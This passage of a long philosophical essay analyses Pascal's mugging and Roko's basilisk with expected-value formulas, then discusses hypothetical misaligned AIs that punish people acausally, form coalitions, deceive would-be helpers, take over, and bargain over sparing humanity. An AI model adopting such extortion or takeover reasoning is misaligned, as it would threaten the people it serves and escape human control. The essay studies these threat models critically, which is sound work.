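Suppose that after the Bayesian correction Pascal's credence in the mugger's powers is only 10⁻¹⁹. Suppose also that a being with such powers who had made this promise would keep it half the time, and would reward a refusal one time in ten. If all the silent muggers cancel, *q*₁ − *q*₂ is 0.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The offer of 10¹⁸ days is then worth 0.04 days and Pascal should refuse it, but an offer of 10²⁰ days would be worth 4 days and he should accept. The correction means the mugger must promise more, but Pascal should still accept a large enough offer. He could avoid this if his credence fell at least as fast as the promises grew, but he has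 already abandoned that defence as ad hoc.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued about whether a promise counts as evidence. One thought that it did, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another replied that this mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, and that if he is one, he has opened with an outrageous lie. The evidence is weaker if the mugger isn't an ordinary person, but it probably still counts for something, since we would expect some link between what any being promises and what it does. The possible lie matters less than it seems to, because a mugger who is lying about his powers can deliver nothing either way. A commenter quoted in *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* doubts that a few statements that anyone could make change the probability significantly, but with 10³⁰ days on offer, even a very small change is enough to matter.

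Hiller and Hasan could say that the silent muggers include some who reward people for resisting a bribe, and that the mugger's speech makes those more relevant too. But the speech would have to raise both sides by the same amount, and they give no reason to expect that. The stranger says only that Pascal has no reason to favour one side. As with Duncan's two gods, that does not make the credences equal. Pascal may then have no definite credences to compare, and classical decision theory requires them.

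The difficulty of estimating such small probabilities doesn't justify refusing every mugger. Allowing for error changes how large a promise must be, but some promises are still large enough. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend points out that the difference between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁹ decides whether the original deal is good. Russell models a Pascal who meets two types of mugger equally often, with probabilities of honesty of 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻²⁰, and who can only guess which type he has met. The average probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger offers just enough days to make the deal look worth 1.5 wallets by Pascal's own estimate. When he guesses the higher probability, the offer is really worth 0.75 wallets, so he should plan to refuse. When he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise ten thousand times as much, so the offer is really worth about 7,500 wallets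 and he should plan to accept. Allowing for error therefore leads him to accept offers from the muggers he trusts least.

The symmetry is weakest where a known mechanism connects the act to the reward. Hájek and Jackson describe a case in which a warlord will release a medicine that could save millions of lives if someone gives her a wallet and it then snows in Los Angeles the following week. The chance is tiny, but paying seems more reasonable here than in the alley, and refusing would not lead to the release of a comparable medicine. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) exploits this weakness with a mugger who asks for a pint of beer and appeals to the minute effects that everyday acts could have on humanity's long-term future. Hiller and Hasan concede that their answer covers such cases only where the effects are symmetrical. They believe at least some are, but defer the argument.

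### Limits on utility and on small probabilities

The usual alternatives are meant to protect Pascal even when the symmetry is imperfect. One is to bound utility, so that no outcome is worth more than some finite limit. If the limit were a trillion wallets, the best possible offer at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ would be worth a ten-thousandth of a wallet. The rival muggers' offers would then only have to cancel roughly, because a difference between *q*₁ and *q*₂ of less than 10⁻¹² would be too small to matter.

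According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists regard unbounded utility as irrational, but if utility is bounded, one can no longer say that an additional happy life adds the same value however many others there are. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give a starker example. If 10 billion happy years come very close to the limit, then a coin toss between 10 billion happy years and an hour of misery is better than a toss between 10⁸⁰ happy years and an hour and one second of misery, because the extra second outweighs all the extra years. They find a limit on badness even harder to accept, since further years of suffering don't seem to matter less and less. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use bounded utility against Yudkowsky's original threat, because that requires a limit on badness.

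Another alternative is to treat any probability below some cut-off as zero. The simplest version fails when the mugger's blow is divided into trillions of moments, because it would ignore every moment and so the whole danger. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only unusually good and unusually bad outcomes, except to break ties. The cut-off still produces odd results. For example, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it.

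They also argue that every solution has some drawback of this kind. In their opening story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of life, and the devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in return for a 0.1% cut in the chance of getting them. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night. Anyone who thinks the final ticket is worse than the first must either reject one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

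In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) avoids a fixed cut-off by proposing that people are rationally required to prefer an option only when it stochastically dominates the alternative, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. If a person is already very uncertain how much value the world contains, many ordinary gambles with higher expected value pass this test. A gamble may fail it if its whole advantage comes from a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff, so Pascal could keep his wallet even if the mugger's promise were slightly more credible than its rivals.

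## Future AIs that make opposite demands

In Pascal's mugging, the only reason to consider rival muggers is that a stranger suggests them. Rivals to the AI in Roko's basilisk are easier to take seriously, since many different AIs could come to power and they would have different goals. Suppose one possible future AI, A, would punish everyone who had not helped to create it, while another, B, would punish everyone who had helped A. B is then an opposite-demand rival to A, and nobody can be safe from both.

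### The two-rival formula

Let pA and pB be the probabilities that A and B come to power, and qA and qB the probabilities that they would then follow through. Let L be the loss to anyone they punish, and c the cost of helping A. A person who does not help A expects to lose pA · qA · L. A person who does help expects to lose pB · qB · L and also pays c. Helping A is therefore better by

(pA · qA − pB · qB) · L − c

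Suppose each AI has a 1% chance of coming to power and a 1% chance of following through, with L = 1,000,000 and c = 1.

| Case | Expected loss if the person does not help | Expected loss if the person helps, including the cost | Helping is better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A exists as a possibility | 100 | 1 | +99 |
| A and B are equally likely | 100 | 101 | −1 |
| A's chance rises to 1.1% | 110 | 101 | +9 |
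| Equal rivals, but helping A takes 0.01 percentage points from B | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the rivals are equal, their threats cancel and only the loss from helping remains, so it is better not to help. If A has a small lead, helping A is better. In the last row, the person's help cuts B's chance from 1% to 0.99%. This lowers the person's expected loss from B's threat from 100 to 99, which exactly offsets the loss from helping.

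"Do not help" remains the right answer as long as A's threat is less than 1% larger than B's. This margin depends on c/L and shrinks as the punishment grows, much like the margin in Duncan's inequality for rival gods. If L is 10,000, A has to be more than twice as likely as B for helping to be the better choice. If L is a billion, A has to be only 0.001% likelier. The same applies to influence over which AI exists. One person can hardly lower B's probability by a hundredth of a percentage point, but if L is a billion, lowering it by one in ten million is enough to make helping as good as not helping.

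The 1% for follow-through is generous, given the objection that an AI gains nothing by punishing past conduct. Such a threat also needs shared information and trust, which, according to *Roko's basilisk*, do not seem to exist. If qA were one in a billion, the expected loss from A's threat would be 0.00001, and nobody should accept a loss of 1 to escape it even if B were impossible. The symmetry argument matters only to someone who has considered those objections and still thinks the expected loss from the threat is greater than the loss from obeying.

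Opposing risks can roughly balance without cancelling. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben considers the possibility that AI might destroy humanity and the possibility that humanity might die out because it never built an AI that could have saved it. He treats both losses as infinite and argues that they cancel as long as each is plausible, so people should build AI for its finite benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease. But two plausible catastrophes need not be equally probable. If the risk of extinction is 2% with AI and 1% without it, building AI carries an extra expected loss of 1% of the value of humanity's future, which could easily exceed the benefits. Treating the losses as infinite doesn't make them cancel, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

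### Which rivals cancel a demand

*Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* (2020) lists other creatures that Roko could have described. One tortures the families of people who did not invent it, one uses a slightly different method of torture, and one farms sweet potatoes and also tortures people. Another tortures both those who did not create it and those who helped create the standard basilisk. The list is meant to show that Roko's definition is arbitrary and that his argument would work just as well for any of these creatures.

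However, most of these creatures don't cancel the standard basilisk's demand. Suppose that A and B each punish everyone who failed to help *them*, and that a person can help only one. With the same figures, helping neither has an expected loss of 200 and helping either one has an expected loss of 101. The person has no reason to prefer A to B, but refusing both now looks worse than it did when A was alone. For the same reason, adding a god who saves only Muslims to Pascal's wager doesn't justify non-belief. Only the creature that also punishes the standard basilisk's helpers gives people a reason not to help the basilisk, and even that creature demands help for itself.

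A large number of such AIs can still weaken each demand, because they divide the total probability among themselves. If *N* equally likely AIs share a total chance of 1%, helping one of them is worth 100/*N* − 1, which is negative when there are more than 100 AIs. A larger punishment offsets this effect, since multiplying L by a thousand raises the threshold to 100,000 AIs.

Dilution also fails if one act can satisfy many AIs. A LessWrong poster who defended a "many gods refutation" of the basilisk acknowledged that donating to AI research in general might benefit every possible AI, but thought an AI might still punish people for not supporting it in particular. That is possible, but an AI that general research had helped create would have less to gain from insisting on specific support.

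### Why the demands might balance

The case for symmetry rests on ignorance about future AIs. In a LessWrong exchange about acausal extortion, a sceptic argued that people can't say what future extorters would want, because a superintelligent AI might have gone through the equivalent of millions of years of history, with several revolutions in its understanding of the world. Nobody knows which acts today would make which AI more likely, or whether they would have any noticeable effect. If people gave in to one threatening AI, other AIs would have a reason to punish them for it.

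The other participant, who was frightened of the basilisk, thought that rivals would matter only if several AIs shared power. If a single AI took control, its threat would still hold. The sceptic rightly replied that the rivals need not exist at the same time. Before anyone knows which AI will win, either A or B could, so their demands conflict even though only one will be able to punish anybody.

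The frightened participant also compared the appeal to ignorance with a mistake about chess. Nobody can predict the exact moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but it would be silly to conclude that it is as likely to give up a queen as a pawn. The sceptic answered that people understand chess well and have watched many games, whereas nobody has comparable experience of acausal threats. The frightened participant replied that the rules of chess alone show that a queen is usually worth more. The comparison shows that someone can be ignorant of the details and still know something about the general tendency. But the goal of chess is fixed and known. To draw a similar conclusion about future AIs, a person would need to know roughly what those AIs will want and whether they will reason in a way that makes punishing the past worthwhile.

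The symmetry argument is most convincing for threats from outside our world. More than 14 years after Roko's post, another LessWrong commenter imagined an AI on Earth called TOM and a superintelligence elsewhere in the multiverse called EGBERT, which has made a trillion simulated copies of TOM. TOM reasons that it is probably one of the copies and so should please EGBERT. The commenter asked how TOM could know that EGBERT existed or what it wanted, and why TOM should obey EGBERT instead of EGBERT-2, which has also made a trillion copies but wants something different. If TOM believes in EGBERT because it thinks all possible worlds exist, it must also believe in EGBERT-2.

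Somebody suggested that TOM could look for hints. The commenter replied that EGBERT cannot reach the original TOM, and that a copy given hints would no longer match the original. TOM therefore knows only that each superintelligence is possible. People wondering about A and B have more evidence, because humans will build whichever AI comes to power and are already working on it.

### Why one demand might be likelier

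In the exchange about the "many gods refutation", one participant pointed out that companies build AI to do economically valuable work, whereas most possible minds could not do anything useful. Even an AI that wiped out humanity to make paperclips would probably have started as a useful product. The AIs likely to be built are therefore a tiny fraction of all possible minds, though still an enormous number.

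This defeats the simplest argument for symmetry, which gives every conceivable AI the same probability, but it doesn't show which of the opposing AIs is more likely. The defender of the refutation replied that an AI built to solve hard problems could still take over and then punish people for obeying the original basilisk. An AI's skill at useful work is little evidence of whether it would punish the people who failed to build it or the people who helped a competitor.

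The symmetry argument requires only that two AIs make opposite demands, and AIs with unrelated goals can do that. An AI that wants to fill the universe with spherical planets made of water and one that wants paperclips would each prefer that people had not helped the other. This answers a related objection, that goals do not come in opposite pairs. The frightened participant gave the example of the water-planet AI. An AI with exactly the reverse goal would be much stranger and much less likely.

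Many people find it more natural for an AI to punish those who did not build it than those who did. An AI that punished its own helpers would make itself less likely to exist if anybody took the threat seriously. This is a good reason to give little weight to an AI version of the Perverse Master, the god who punishes people for wagering on him. But that reason does not apply to B, which punishes people for helping A. If only one of them can win, B gains from discouraging A's helpers just as A gains from encouraging them.

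However, B may gain less from deterring someone from helping A than A gains from the help, because A gets the whole increase in its own chance of winning, while all of A's competitors share the benefit of deterrence. If ten competitors share it equally, each gains only a tenth of what A loses, and each would prefer to leave the punishing to the others. This is some reason to think qB is lower than qA. With the figures above, halving qB to 0.5% makes helping A better by 49.

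B may also exist only as a response to A. Its description has to mention A, which makes B the more complicated idea, and B has no reason to threaten anyone unless people might help A. The frightened participant conceded that people know very little, but still thought a simple basilisk was more likely than one that tortures people for obeying the simple basilisk. The best answer is that B could follow a more general rule that doesn't mention A, such as punishing anyone who gives in to extortion. The sceptic thought many possible AIs would have a reason to do this, because giving in to an extorter always encourages more extortion, and the frightened participant agreed.

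The last of these arguments was about fame. More people have heard of Roko's basilisk than of any rival, so the frightened participant thought an AI was more likely to settle on that role. The sceptic thought an idea's fame among humans would have almost no effect on which AI comes to exist. Fame can still affect whether an AI carries out its threat, since a threat nobody has heard of cannot change what anybody does. But A's fame gives it little advantage with people who take part in such arguments, because anyone who has read the objection about rivals has also heard of B.

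The difference pA · qA − pB · qB is unlikely to be exactly zero, because these considerations concern different things and would balance only by coincidence. But none of them settles whether the difference is positive or negative.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Moral philosophers have a similar problem with the distant effects of ordinary acts. Helping an old lady across the road delays her, the helper and everyone they later meet by a few seconds. That delay is enough to change which children some of those people conceive, and those children will affect the world for centuries, for good or ill. The philosopher Hilary Greaves asks in *Cluelessness* whether this leaves people with no idea which acts are better.

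Greaves thinks these effects cancel in expectation but not in reality. She compares them with a random walk, in which someone takes many steps forward or backward at random. The typical distance from the start grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so more effects usually mean a larger total. The expected effects cancel because for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which the dictator comes to power because nobody helped her. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless, because a person should give the two stories equal credence and decide based on the foreseeable effects.

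This reasoning needs some version of the principle of indifference, which tells people to give possibilities equal credence when they have no more evidence for one than for another. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf and knows nothing about the colours of the covers, the principle seems to give "red" a credence of one half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much less when they are red, blue, green and so on. Greaves accepts that nobody knows exactly how to restrict the principle, but she thinks it clearly works when each story has an exact counterpart.

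Dividing up possible AIs raises the same difficulty. Suppose that the AIs making demands about A have a total chance of 2%, and that each would follow through 1% of the time. Dividing them into those that punish refusal and those that punish helping gives each group 1%, and helping A is worse by 1. Splitting the second group into competitors of A and AIs opposed to all extortion gives each of the three groups a third of the 2%, and helping A is worse by about 68. With two kinds that punish refusal and one that punishes helping, helping A is better by about 66. The principle of indifference gives a different answer each time, and none of the three divisions is obviously the right one.

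Greaves calls the harder situation complex cluelessness. It arises when a person has some reasons to think that one act would tend to have much better unforeseeable effects, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably makes the population larger, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, and no reasonable principle requires people to give two conclusions equal credence whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

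TOM's dilemma is close to simple cluelessness, since EGBERT-2 is an exact counterpart of EGBERT. The choice between A and B is a case of complex cluelessness because it involves particular reasons with no exact counterparts: the desire to be built, the shared benefits of deterring A's helpers, and the greater complexity of a rival that responds to A. Hiller and Hasan's rule for pairing off rival muggers would not apply to this choice either.

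### A range of probabilities

Greaves suggests that a person in this position might have imprecise credences, which means that a whole set of probabilities represents their state of mind. Suppose that pA could be anything from 0.9% to 1.1%, with the other figures as before. Helping A is then somewhere between 11 worse and 9 better. She compares three rules for choosing in such cases:

| Rule | What it says | Result for helping A |
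|---|---|---|
| Liberal | An act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set | The person may help or not help |
| Restrictive | An act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any probability in the set | Neither act is permissible |
| Supervaluational | If an act is permissible on some probabilities in the set and not on others, there is no fact about whether it is permissible | Neither act is definitely permissible or impermissible |

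As exact symmetry implies, none of these rules says that the person ought not to help A. The liberal rule comes closest to what a sceptic about the basilisk wants because it allows people to ignore A, though it also allows them to obey A.

If two acts are exactly equal in value, a slight improvement to one settles the choice, but with imprecise credences it may not. Raising the burden of helping A from 1 to 5 moves the range to between 15 worse and 5 better than refusing, so the person still has no verdict. Only a burden of more than 10 would make refusal better across the whole range. People who say that the threats "cancel" and that everyday burdens should therefore decide are assuming an exact tie, which ignorance doesn't justify.

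Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable, if the discomfort reflects something real. She is not sure that it does. A rational person might just have to settle on precise credences and act on them. She also points out that ordinary choices, such as which job to accept, have the same structure, and most people make them without being paralysed. The engineer with two job offers would have faced complex cluelessness even without considering A₂'s penalty.

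### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Both the formula and the range of probabilities assume that the person knows which AIs to consider. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that ordinary expected utility is a poor guide for people who want to do the most good overall, because they can't conceive of many of the futures that matter. DiGiovanni (2026) adds in *Cluelessness* that the possibilities they can conceive of are often too vague to evaluate. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers many different outcomes.

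DiGiovanni argues that unknown considerations don't necessarily cancel in expectation, because not knowing which side they favor doesn't make the two sides precisely equal. Discovering a new possibility also changes what a person should expect about those still undiscovered, and there is no reason for that change to be the same on both sides.

In the debate about the basilisk, someone who had heard only of A would have found helping better by 99. Learning of an equally likely B changes that to −1. An equally likely third AI, which punishes those who let B scare them away from A, changes it back to +99. The answer keeps alternating as people think of more AIs, so it depends on where they stop. It stops alternating if each AI is less likely than the one it responds to. If each is four-fifths as likely, the successive values are +99, +19, +83 and +32, and they eventually settle near +55. The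 frightened participant on LessWrong similarly suspected that each further step needed to reverse the basilisk's demand might be harder to believe than the last. However, this calculation includes only AIs that respond to one another in sequence, and someone may think of one that doesn't fit the sequence.

DiGiovanni concludes that concern for the total good gives nobody a reason to prefer any act to any other. People can still have other reasons to choose, such as honesty or compassion. It also does not follow directly that a person worried only about their own punishment is clueless, because whether an act will lead to that punishment is a much narrower question than how it affects the whole future. But Greaves notes that the problem has the same structure for someone who cares only about their own family.

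Critics think the conclusion is too strong. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* accepts that such questions are difficult, but objects that it is too early to rule out reaching a reasonable judgment through careful investigation. This seems a fair point about A and B, since people may learn more about which AIs companies will build and how those AIs make decisions. The dispute continues, and the Effective Altruism Forum has held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* with an essay competition for replies to DiGiovanni.

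Someone who disagrees with DiGiovanni could respond to the basilisk by setting aside, or "bracketing", the consequences they are clueless about and deciding on the rest. If those consequences include the threats from both A and B, all that remains is what the person would give up by helping, so they should not help. The symmetry argument leads to the same conclusion, but it relies on the claim that the threats are equal. Bracketing relies instead on the claim that a reason too uncertain to weigh should not count at all, which DiGiovanni rejects as a way of judging what is best overall.

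### Bidding for helpers

Possible AIs that compete for the same helpers might offer better terms instead of making opposite threats. A commenter on LessWrong described such a competition. The basilisk demands everything a person has and offers only to spare them. A competitor called Roko's Judge makes the same demand and threat but adds a great reward, so people should prefer it. Roko's Discounter offers the same terms as the Judge for a thousand dollars, or even one cent. Roko's Benefactor keeps the reward and the low price but punishes nobody. The commenter thought that humans would choose the Benefactor and so bring about a utopia.

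To test this, suppose the four AIs are equally likely, with the same 1% probabilities as before, and the reward is as good as the punishment is bad. Suppose also that a lifetime of service counts as a loss of 50 and a token contribution as a loss of 1.

| AI | Price | What a helper gets | Helper's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basilisk | 50 | Escapes punishment | 50 |
| Judge | 50 | Escapes punishment and receives the reward | 150 |
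| Discounter | 1 | Escapes punishment and receives the reward | 199 |
| Benefactor | 1 | Receives the reward | 99 |

A self-interested person who can help only one AI should choose the Discounter. The Benefactor would not punish anyone for refusing, so there is less to gain by helping it. The commenter recognised that the last step also assumes that most people would rather live in a world with less suffering. That may well be true of the people who decide what to build, but competition for selfish helpers reduces what the AIs demand without removing the threat.

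The commenter also assumed that an AI's chance of existing depends entirely on how much support it attracts, but it depends heavily on what researchers can build. Someone replied that the Discounter would lose for a different reason, because its low prices would bring in resources too slowly. They argued that an AI would do better to charge rich people more, promise them more and keep the arrangement secret. They ended with Roko's Deceiver, an AI that promises whatever attracts the most help and then breaks every promise.

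The Deceiver is a serious problem for the competition argument, because a larger promise gives an AI more reason to break it after receiving the help. If the reward doubles while the chance of receiving it halves, the offer is worth no more than before. No AI can make an offer before it exists, so the bidding consists only of people's guesses about what various AIs would do. People would have to tell a Benefactor from a Deceiver, just as they would have to tell a real basilisk from a bluff.

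### A coalition of misaligned AIs

In the 2010 discussion of Nelson's plan, the participant who saw no reason not to help misaligned AIs treated them as a single side opposed to an aligned AI. On this view, the two sides' threats do not cancel out, because the misaligned side is much more likely to win and can outweigh any "counterweight" from the aligned AI.

Suppose misaligned AIs have a combined 90% chance of winning, an aligned AI has a 10% chance, and all of them are equally likely to carry out their threats and promises. If every misaligned AI joins a threat to punish people who work on alignment, the aligned AI would have to offer those people a reward nine times as good as the punishment is bad to offset it. If the misaligned AIs that join have a combined chance of only 10%, the reward needs to be just as good as the punishment is bad. The reward needed therefore depends more on the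 combined chance of the AIs making the threat than on how many AIs are misaligned.

The New York Times reported in 2025 that the blogger Ziz LaSota had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. LaSota wrote that she had come to believe that "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

The frightened participant in the exchange about acausal extortion similarly argued that misaligned AIs could act as a group in threatening humanity. They might want very different things, but none of them cares about human suffering and all of them would like to exist in more of the possible futures. The sceptic thought they were no more natural allies than any other group of AIs, since they would differ from one another as much as from an aligned AI. Some might even care about the welfare of all beings. The sceptic also guessed that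 aligned AIs might form the largest single cluster, because successful attempts at alignment would produce similar AIs, while failures could vary widely.

The frightened participant has a point about alignment research specifically. Such research makes every misaligned AI less likely, so all of them would gain if people gave it up, even though they would disagree about which of them should exist. But this shared interest doesn't ensure that each would carry out the punishment. Whichever misaligned AI came to power would find it as hard to follow through as Roko's AI would, and it would have benefited from people's fear of the rest of the coalition even if it would never have punished anyone itself. An AI that followed a logical decision theory might still punish people for the coalition's sake if it expected the other members to reason as it did, but AIs with unrelated origins and goals may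 have little reason to expect that of one another.

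## Bargains between the AI that is built and those that might have been

Possible AIs can make offers as well as threats. Nelson's 2007 plan was close to a trade, and a similar bargain might work even on an AI that is sure it is not in a simulation. People who succeeded in building an aligned AI could use a few of their resources to promote the goals of misaligned AIs, but only those that would have spared humanity if they had won. A misaligned AI that foresaw this might leave people alive on Earth so that its goals would be promoted in branches it will never see.

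### When both sides gain

Let *q* be the probability that an aligned AI wins, *s* the share of a universe that a misaligned winner gives up by sparing people, and *P* the share that the successful branches pay. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and cares equally about paperclips in every branch, should accept if

*q* · *P* > (1 − *q*) · *s*

Suppose *q* is 20%, sparing people takes one part in 100 million of a universe, and the AI receives one part in 10 million in return. By sparing people, the AI then gives up 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ of a universe in expectation and gains 2 × 10⁻⁸.

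The people who pay give up the same 2 × 10⁻⁸ in expectation. In return, humanity survives on Earth in the 80% of cases where it would have died. Let *V* be the value they place on that survival, compared with the value of a whole universe. They gain if

(1 − *q*) · *V* > *q* · *P*

Some deal will suit both sides whenever *V* is greater than *s*. People who would give up a small part of a distant future to keep their families alive easily meet this condition, but people who care only about how much good their resources can create will not, because one planet is far less than a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe.

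The probability *q* drops out of that condition, but it sets the price, and a low enough *q* makes the price unaffordable.

| Chance that an aligned AI wins | Lowest payment the AI accepts for giving up one part in 100 million |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 part in 25 million |
| 1% | about 1 part in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1% of a universe |
| 1 in 100 million | almost a whole universe |

The two sides also have to predict each other. Nobody in a successful branch can see what a misaligned AI did elsewhere, so they must work out what it would have done, perhaps by simulating it. Suppose they get this right with probability *r*, whichever way the AI behaves. An AI that kills everyone still collects the payment with probability 1 − *r*, so sparing people is better only if

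*q* · *P* · (2*r* − 1) > (1 − *q*) · *s*

In the example, *r* must be above 70%. If people paid ten times as much, 52% would be enough. The AI has to predict whether people would pay. If it thinks the chance is only 50%, and people's predictions are perfect, its expected earnings fall to 1 × 10⁻⁸, barely more than the cost.

### Why a cooperative decision theory is not enough

Nate Soares, one of the developers of functional decision theory, argued in 2022 that decision theory does not by itself secure humanity a good outcome. Some people had suggested that a misaligned AI following a logical decision theory would leave humanity a few stars because such agents cooperate with each other. Soares answered that these agents cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. For example, if someone fills both of Newcomb's boxes regardless of what the agent will do, an agent following a logical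 decision theory takes both.

People who release an AI in the hope of being repaid make the same mistake as someone who fills both boxes. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that it will later give them half the universe, and they release it because 25% of the universe in expectation is better than their alternatives. They would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so the AI gains nothing by keeping the bargain. To make the release depend on what the AI would actually do, they would have to understand its mind in depth. Soares thought that anyone who could do that could build an aligned AI instead.

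He also rejected a plan to ask the AI for half the universe and use part of that half to reward simulated copies of it. The reward would come out of what the AI gave up, so it could not be larger than the loss. If the reward is 1% of a universe, the AI ends up with 51% by agreeing and 100% by refusing.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi accepted most of this in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, but thought Soares had overlooked the strongest proposal. In it, the resources offered to the AI would come from branches where alignment succeeds, and people would ask for one planet instead of half the universe. People in those branches would simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. If a misaligned AI took over in a simulation and left people free on Earth for at least a billion years, it would receive ten planets in the real universe.

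The AI would also have to alter itself so that it could never harm people. It would have to do this before it was clever enough to find out whether it was in a simulation. It could then conquer the rest of the universe. A paperclip maximiser would lose one planet if it was real and gain ten if it was simulated. Matolcsi thought even an AI that refused the bargain should get a server to run on, so that no AI would have reason to regret its creation.

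Asking for so little also avoids a problem Soares raised, that people do not know how to tell an AI exactly what to do with half a universe. Leaving people alone is much easier to specify. Matolcsi would deduct from the ten planets for everyone killed in the takeover, but would still give the AI two for leaving some population permanently alive and free.

The AI may lose more from delay, since it could expand sooner by turning the whole Earth into a factory for space probes. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. Allowing for alien civilisations that might claim territory in the meantime, he estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million. If everyone alive today owned an equal share of the future, 80 people would own that much between them. With a 20%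 chance of success, people would have to give up four times as much, which means 320 people giving up their whole share or many more giving up a little.

One commenter objected that leaving people alive could threaten the AI's victory, because a year's delay gives someone time to build a rival. Another thought the bargain would require far more than one part in 10 million if it had to change how the AI took over, not just what it did afterwards. Matolcsi concedes that his plan probably wouldn't stop an AI from killing a great many people during a takeover if that helped it win.

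Soares and several others pointed out that the simulations add nothing for an AI that counts paperclips across all branches. Such an AI cares about *q* and the total payment, however many copies of it people run. Matolcsi agreed, but he was not confident that the first AI to take over would reason this way. An AI that followed CDT would ignore payments in other branches but might respond to a real chance of being in a simulation. He therefore preferred a million simulations with ten planets each to a single payment of ten million planets.

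### Seventy-five coin tosses

Soares's main objection was that *q* may be far from 20%. A person can be 20% confident of success without humanity succeeding in 20% of branches, because unknown facts may already have nearly settled the outcome. If they have settled it against humanity, the few branches that succeed need a long run of quantum luck. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares imagined a run of 75 lucky coin tosses. Humanity would then succeed in one branch for about every 4 × 10²² in which it failed, and the survivors could hardly buy the others a single star with everything they owned.

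Matolcsi replied that the successful branches could have split off long ago. He thought that even over five years, a war or a change in one country's laws could make a large difference. He added that if quantum luck hardly affected the outcome, Soares would do better to buy bed nets than to work on AI safety. A commenter on Matolcsi's post quantified this argument. The commenter reasoned that Soares's birth depended on quantum chance, so if his existence lowers the risk by even one part in 10 billion, at least roughly that share of branches must succeed, which is vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

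This is a good argument against 2⁻⁷⁵, but it doesn't make the bargain workable. At odds of one in 10 billion, compensating an AI for a year's delay would take about a hundred universes. Matolcsi accepted that such a delay would be hard to compensate for even at odds of one in a billion.

Soares said that 75 was the threshold at which a star becomes too much to offer, not an estimate of humanity's position. He thought that 75 lucky tosses would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years back, when they could still change who was born. Survivors whose history split from ours last year would remember us and want to save us, but there may be almost none of them. Survivors may be much more common if the split came centuries ago, but they would have far more doomed populations to care about.

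His other objection was that survivors would not know which civilisations had really fallen. He compared this to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box. Anyone can describe a plausible arrangement of its particles now, but almost none of those arrangements would lead back to the corner if time ran in reverse. Nearly everything survivors gave might likewise go to AIs from histories that never happened.

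Matolcsi answered that a real AI is no better at telling whether its own history is one that physics would produce. He offered to bet 100 dollars on the point before a panel of judges. He convinced Soares while the two were drafting the terms, and Soares withdrew the objection in a comment on Matolcsi's post. Survivors could, for instance, watch real alien species in their own universe and wait for one to launch a misaligned AI. The AI should take the deal as long as it cannot tell which situation it is in.

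### Where the two authors ended

Soares still thought that the talk of simulations obscured what would happen, because aliens who want to save a species don't need to deceive its AI. They can openly offer it a star for stored copies of the people it killed. Some aliens might give those people a pleasant life, but others might want them for reasons of their own, so he expected the result to be strange more often than nice. He conceded that the share of aliens who would act from something like a contract was "not vanishingly small", although his earlier arguments had implied that it was.

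Matolcsi came to describe the plan as insurance between young civilisations that do not yet know how well they will do. A commenter on his post had worked out an example. Three planets each have a 50% chance of losing control to an AI, and the inhabitants of each would give as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. If they agree that any planet that keeps control will use some of its resources to save the others, a planet's people die only if all three fail. Their chance of survival then rises from 50% to 87.5% if the outcomes are independent, but stays at 50% if the planets always succeed or fail together.

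Soares thought the second case closer to the truth. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who wants to join an insurance pool with healthy people. The reply was that the smoker could have joined at ten. An agent that follows a logical decision theory might honour the policy it would have chosen at that age, even after learning that it was healthy. But Soares distrusted an agreement that works only if nobody thinks about it too hard, and he expected competent civilisations to find better deals. The importance of correlation also raises the question of whether civilisations should deliberately choose differently from one another, which is the subject of a LessWrong post from May 2025.

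An ally of Soares noted that such bargains multiply the benefits of building an aligned AI but provide none if no branch builds one, because nobody could then offer anything in exchange. The prospect of bargaining on behalf of other branches is therefore an extra reason to work on alignment, and gives people no reason to help a misaligned AI win. Writers have continued to discuss the proposal in LessWrong posts that link to Matolcsi's, including one from September 2025 on deaths from an AI takeover and one from February 2026 on whether reward-seeking AIs would respond to distant incentives.

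### Rival buyers

Many different misaligned AIs might take over, but this need not increase how much a successful branch has to give. Matolcsi and the defenders of Nelson's plan both say that each successful branch can pick one AI at random to compensate.

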